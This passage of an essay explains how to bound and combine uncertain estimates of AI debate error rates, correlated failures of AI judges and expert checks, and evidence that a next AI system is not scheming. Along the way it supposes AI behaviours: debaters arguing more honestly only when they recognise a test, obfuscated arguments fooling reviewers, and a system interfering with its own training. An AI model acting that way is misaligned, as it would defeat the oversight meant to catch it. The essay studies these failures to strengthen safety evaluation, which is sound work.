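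| Assumed limit on the error rate for uncheckable questions | Limit on *u* | Highest overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same as for expert-checked questions | 6% | 4.0% |
| Twice as high | 12% | 5.2% |
| Three times as high | 18% | 6.4% |
| Five times as high | 30% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as high | 60% | 14.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 22.8% |

If the developer can tolerate an overall error rate of 8%, *u* must be no higher than 26%, a little over four times the expert-checked rate. People can then argue about whether 26% is plausible. The "twice as high" limit is somewhat doubtful, since the measured error rate had already tripled between the questions a program can check and the ones experts can check.

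Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, faced a more extreme version of this problem. By 6 April 2020, Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population, and 19.5% of those tested were positive. With no assumption about everyone else, the possible infection rate covered a range more than 99 points wide. Most people could get a test only if they had symptoms or had been near an infected person, so Manski and Molinari assumed that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested ones. They also assumed that 10% to 40% of negative results were wrong. At most 19.5% + 0.4 × 80.5% = 51.7% of tested people were therefore infected, and the same limit applied to everyone else. Under these assumptions, the state's infection rate was between 0.1% and 51.7%.

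For debate, the opposite assumption is probably the most credible. Questions whose answers nobody can check are likely to be harder for the judge too, so *u* is probably at least 6%. This assumption raises the lower end of the range from 2.8% to 4.0% but leaves the upper end, which is what matters for safety, at 22.8%.

An error in one group's estimate can spread to another's. In the Illinois estimate, the figure of 40% for wrong negative results affected the limit for tested people and, through it, the limit for untested people. In the debate example, the limit on *u* depends on the experts' figure in the same way. If experts recognise only half of the wrong verdicts, the true rate in their group is 12%, and the limit on *u*, which is twice that rate, is 24%. The upper end is then 1.0% + 3.6% + 4.8%, or 9.4%, instead of 5.2%.

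### Two checks that each miss 10%

Developers can also apply two checks to the same verdicts, such as an expert review and a second AI judge. Suppose each check misses 10% of 200 wrong verdicts. If the checks miss cases independently, about 1% (10% × 10%), or two verdicts, will get past both. If they miss the same cases, 10%, or 20 verdicts, will get past both, because the second check catches nothing the first one missed.

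The miss rates alone can't show which of these is closer to the truth. The overlap could be anything from 0%, if each check catches everything the other misses, to 10%. Limits like these are named after the probability theorist Maurice Fréchet, who studied them in 1951. If *m* is the miss rate of each check and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = *m*<sup>2</sup> + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

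For AI judges, *r* can be large. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI models that judged the same 1,000 items. If two checks each missed 10% of wrong verdicts and their misses had that correlation, both would miss about 4.5% of wrong verdicts, compared with 1% if the checks were independent.

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such item on average. About half of the wrong labels on those items were "contradiction", which was the right label for only 16.5% of all items, so a shared tendency to choose that label probably caused many of the errors.

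The rule of thumb for debates that fail together also applies to judges. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, dividing 9 by 1 + 8 × 0.39 gives about 2.2, so the panel's votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would carry no more information than about 2.6 independent ones.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives a somewhat better figure, with ten open-weight judges equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

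Developers can measure how often two checks miss the same flaws, at least for the kinds of flaw they plant, by running both checks on the same planted flaws. If each check misses 20 of 200 flaws, and nine of those are missed by both, the share missed by both is 4.5%.

### Ten papers and one shared assumption

Bowkis and colleagues find the same problem in the plan to have each generation of AI systems produce evidence that the next is safe. The plan requires combining this evidence into an overall safety assessment, which they define as an estimate of the probability that the next system is not scheming. A scheming system covertly pursues a hidden objective.

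In one example, ten research papers each provide evidence that the next system isn't scheming. Treating the papers as independent makes scheming look very unlikely. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory is wrong, they could all be misleading.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is scheming. Each paper reports one test, which an honest system passes 80% of the time. A scheming system passes 40% of the time if the shared theory is right and 80% if it is wrong. The developer thinks the theory is 90% likely to be right, so each paper can correctly state that a scheming system would pass its test 44% of the time.

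The system passes all ten tests. The theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, and allowing for this puts the chance of scheming at about 2.5%. A developer who treats the results as independent will put it at about 0.06%, roughly one-fortieth as high. Another hundred papers that relied on the same theory would lower the 2.5% only to about 2.4%. Each paper's result was correct for its own test, and the mistake was combining them as if they were independent.

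Bowkis and colleagues trace such links to several sources. AI systems that write the papers may share weights, training data and the biases of whatever rewarded them during training. Human reviewers share blind spots, and research programmes share methods and concepts.

Some of these links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are hard to see. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can be linked even when no two of them are. For example, if two people each record a coin toss and a third records whether the coins match, any two of the records are independent, but together they determine the third. Links can also appear suddenly. If the next system learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at the same time.

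Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion is true if all the steps are true. A safety assessment has to combine probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues say existing forms of debate have no satisfactory way to do this. A judge could therefore reach the right verdict on each of the ten papers, for an error rate of zero, while the developer still drew a wrong conclusion from them that nobody could check.

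Researchers have suggested some possible remedies. An AI system could pick out a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but developers would have to trust its choice. Safety engineers sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another, but these can include only links that somebody has recognised. An AI system could also write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research found, and these could be scored by how well a second system can predict the original conclusions from them. This would give reviewers less to read, but if the original papers shared a mistake, a good summary would probably repeat it.

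### What agreement between methods is worth

When two methods give similar error rates, their agreement is informative only if they would have disagreed had the true rate been much higher. That depends on whether the same failure could make both estimates too low.

Answer keys work only if the test questions resemble the real ones, expert audits only if experts notice what the judge missed, planted flaws only if they are about as hard to find as natural ones, and extrapolation only if the trend continues. But some failures affect several methods at once. If debaters argue more honestly whenever they recognise a test, the estimates from answer keys, planted flaws and extrapolation will all be too low, because all three use debates that researchers set up. All three could give 3% when the true rate was 20%. An expert audit of ordinary verdicts, chosen at random after the debates had ended,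 would not have this weakness. If it also gave 3%, that would be much better evidence than agreement among the other three.

Obfuscated arguments would mislead a different set of methods. They would not affect the detection rate for planted flaws, and they could fool experts who judge a verdict by reading the winning argument. A program's output could still expose the wrong verdict, so if programs and experts agreed on a set of questions, that would be good evidence that the experts weren't missing many such errors on them.

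Using an AI model as the second check is riskier. Kim and colleagues had each AI judge score other models by comparing their answers with its own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, because a judge marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

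Two lists of errors can mostly match and still miss many errors. Suppose two expert teams review the same 1,000 verdicts and each finds 30 wrong ones, with 24 on both lists. If the teams work independently, each finds about 80% of the errors, so there are about 37 or 38 in total. The teams have found 36 between them, which suggests that only one or two remain. But the lists would look exactly the same if another 40 verdicts were wrong because of arguments that neither team could fault.

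### What disagreement reveals

Several ranges for the same quantity can be combined by keeping only the values that lie in all of them. In an example from Manski, data from three doctors put their patients' chance of survival at 40% to 70%, 20% to 60%, and 50% to 100%. If the true chance is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%. The narrowest range, 40% to 70%, does not affect this result.

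If the ranges don't overlap, at least one assumption is wrong. For example, an expert audit might put debate's error rate on some yes-or-no questions at no more than 5%. If the verdict changes on 16% of the questions when the developer repeats the debates, the error rate must be at least 8%, because one of the two verdicts on each of those questions is wrong. If there are enough debates to rule out chance, the two figures can't both be right.

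*Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) describes, for a different setting, how to relax an assumption gradually until the results are consistent. The same can be done here with the most doubtful assumption, that the experts recognise every wrong verdict. If they recognise only a share *s*, the audit's upper limit rises to 5%/*s*, which reaches 8% when *s* is 62.5%. Reconciling the estimates this way therefore requires the experts to miss at least three in eight wrong verdicts. Alternatively, some questions may not have one right answer, in which case a changed verdict doesn't prove an error. Either explanation gives the developer something specific to investigate, which two matching estimates would not have done.

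Averaging conflicting estimates doesn't ensure an accurate result. Manski describes how climate scientists combine dozens of models into a single projection, partly because they think policymakers need one. The average of conflicting estimates has a lower squared error than the estimates have on average, but this follows from algebra, however inaccurate the estimates are. If two methods estimate debate's error rate at 2% and 6% when the truth is 10%, their squared errors are 64 and 16, which average 40. The average estimate, 4%, has a squared error of 36. It is still further from the truth than the 6% estimate, and all three estimates are far too low.

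Manski recommends keeping the whole range and choosing the action with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best one available. Suppose debate is worth using if its error rate is below 10%, and its value falls linearly as the rate rises. With a range of 2.8% to 22.8%, the maximum regret is 12.8 points for using debate and 7.2 for not using it, so the rule favours not using it. Changing only the assumption about questions that nobody can check narrows the range to 2.8% to 5.2%, and using debate is then always the better choice.

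### Imperfect arguments that fail differently

Shared assumptions can make it more likely that all the claims in a safety case are true. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has four main claims that must all be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 66%. If shared assumptions make the claims tend to be true or false together, that chance can be as high as 90%. Buhl and colleagues state their claims as true or false to keep the sketch readable, but say that a real safety case should preferably use probabilities.

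Shared assumptions are a problem when arguments are meant to back each other up. Buhl and colleagues suggest adding other evidence to the argument from debate, such as tests that tempt the system to misbehave or studies of its internal workings. They think a developer could build "a decent safety case" from several such imperfect arguments, provided they are independent.

This reply to Bowkis and colleagues is reasonable, and it doesn't require fully independent arguments. Suppose a developer has three arguments that a system is safe, each with a 20% chance of being unsound. If they are independent, the chance that all three are unsound is 0.8%. But if 5 of those 20 percentage points come from a mistake that would ruin all three arguments, such as a blind spot of the AI systems that helped write them, the chance is about 5.4%. That is still much lower than the 20% for one argument. A fourth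 argument with the same weakness would lower it only to about 5.1%, whereas halving the chance of the shared mistake would lower it to about 2.9%.
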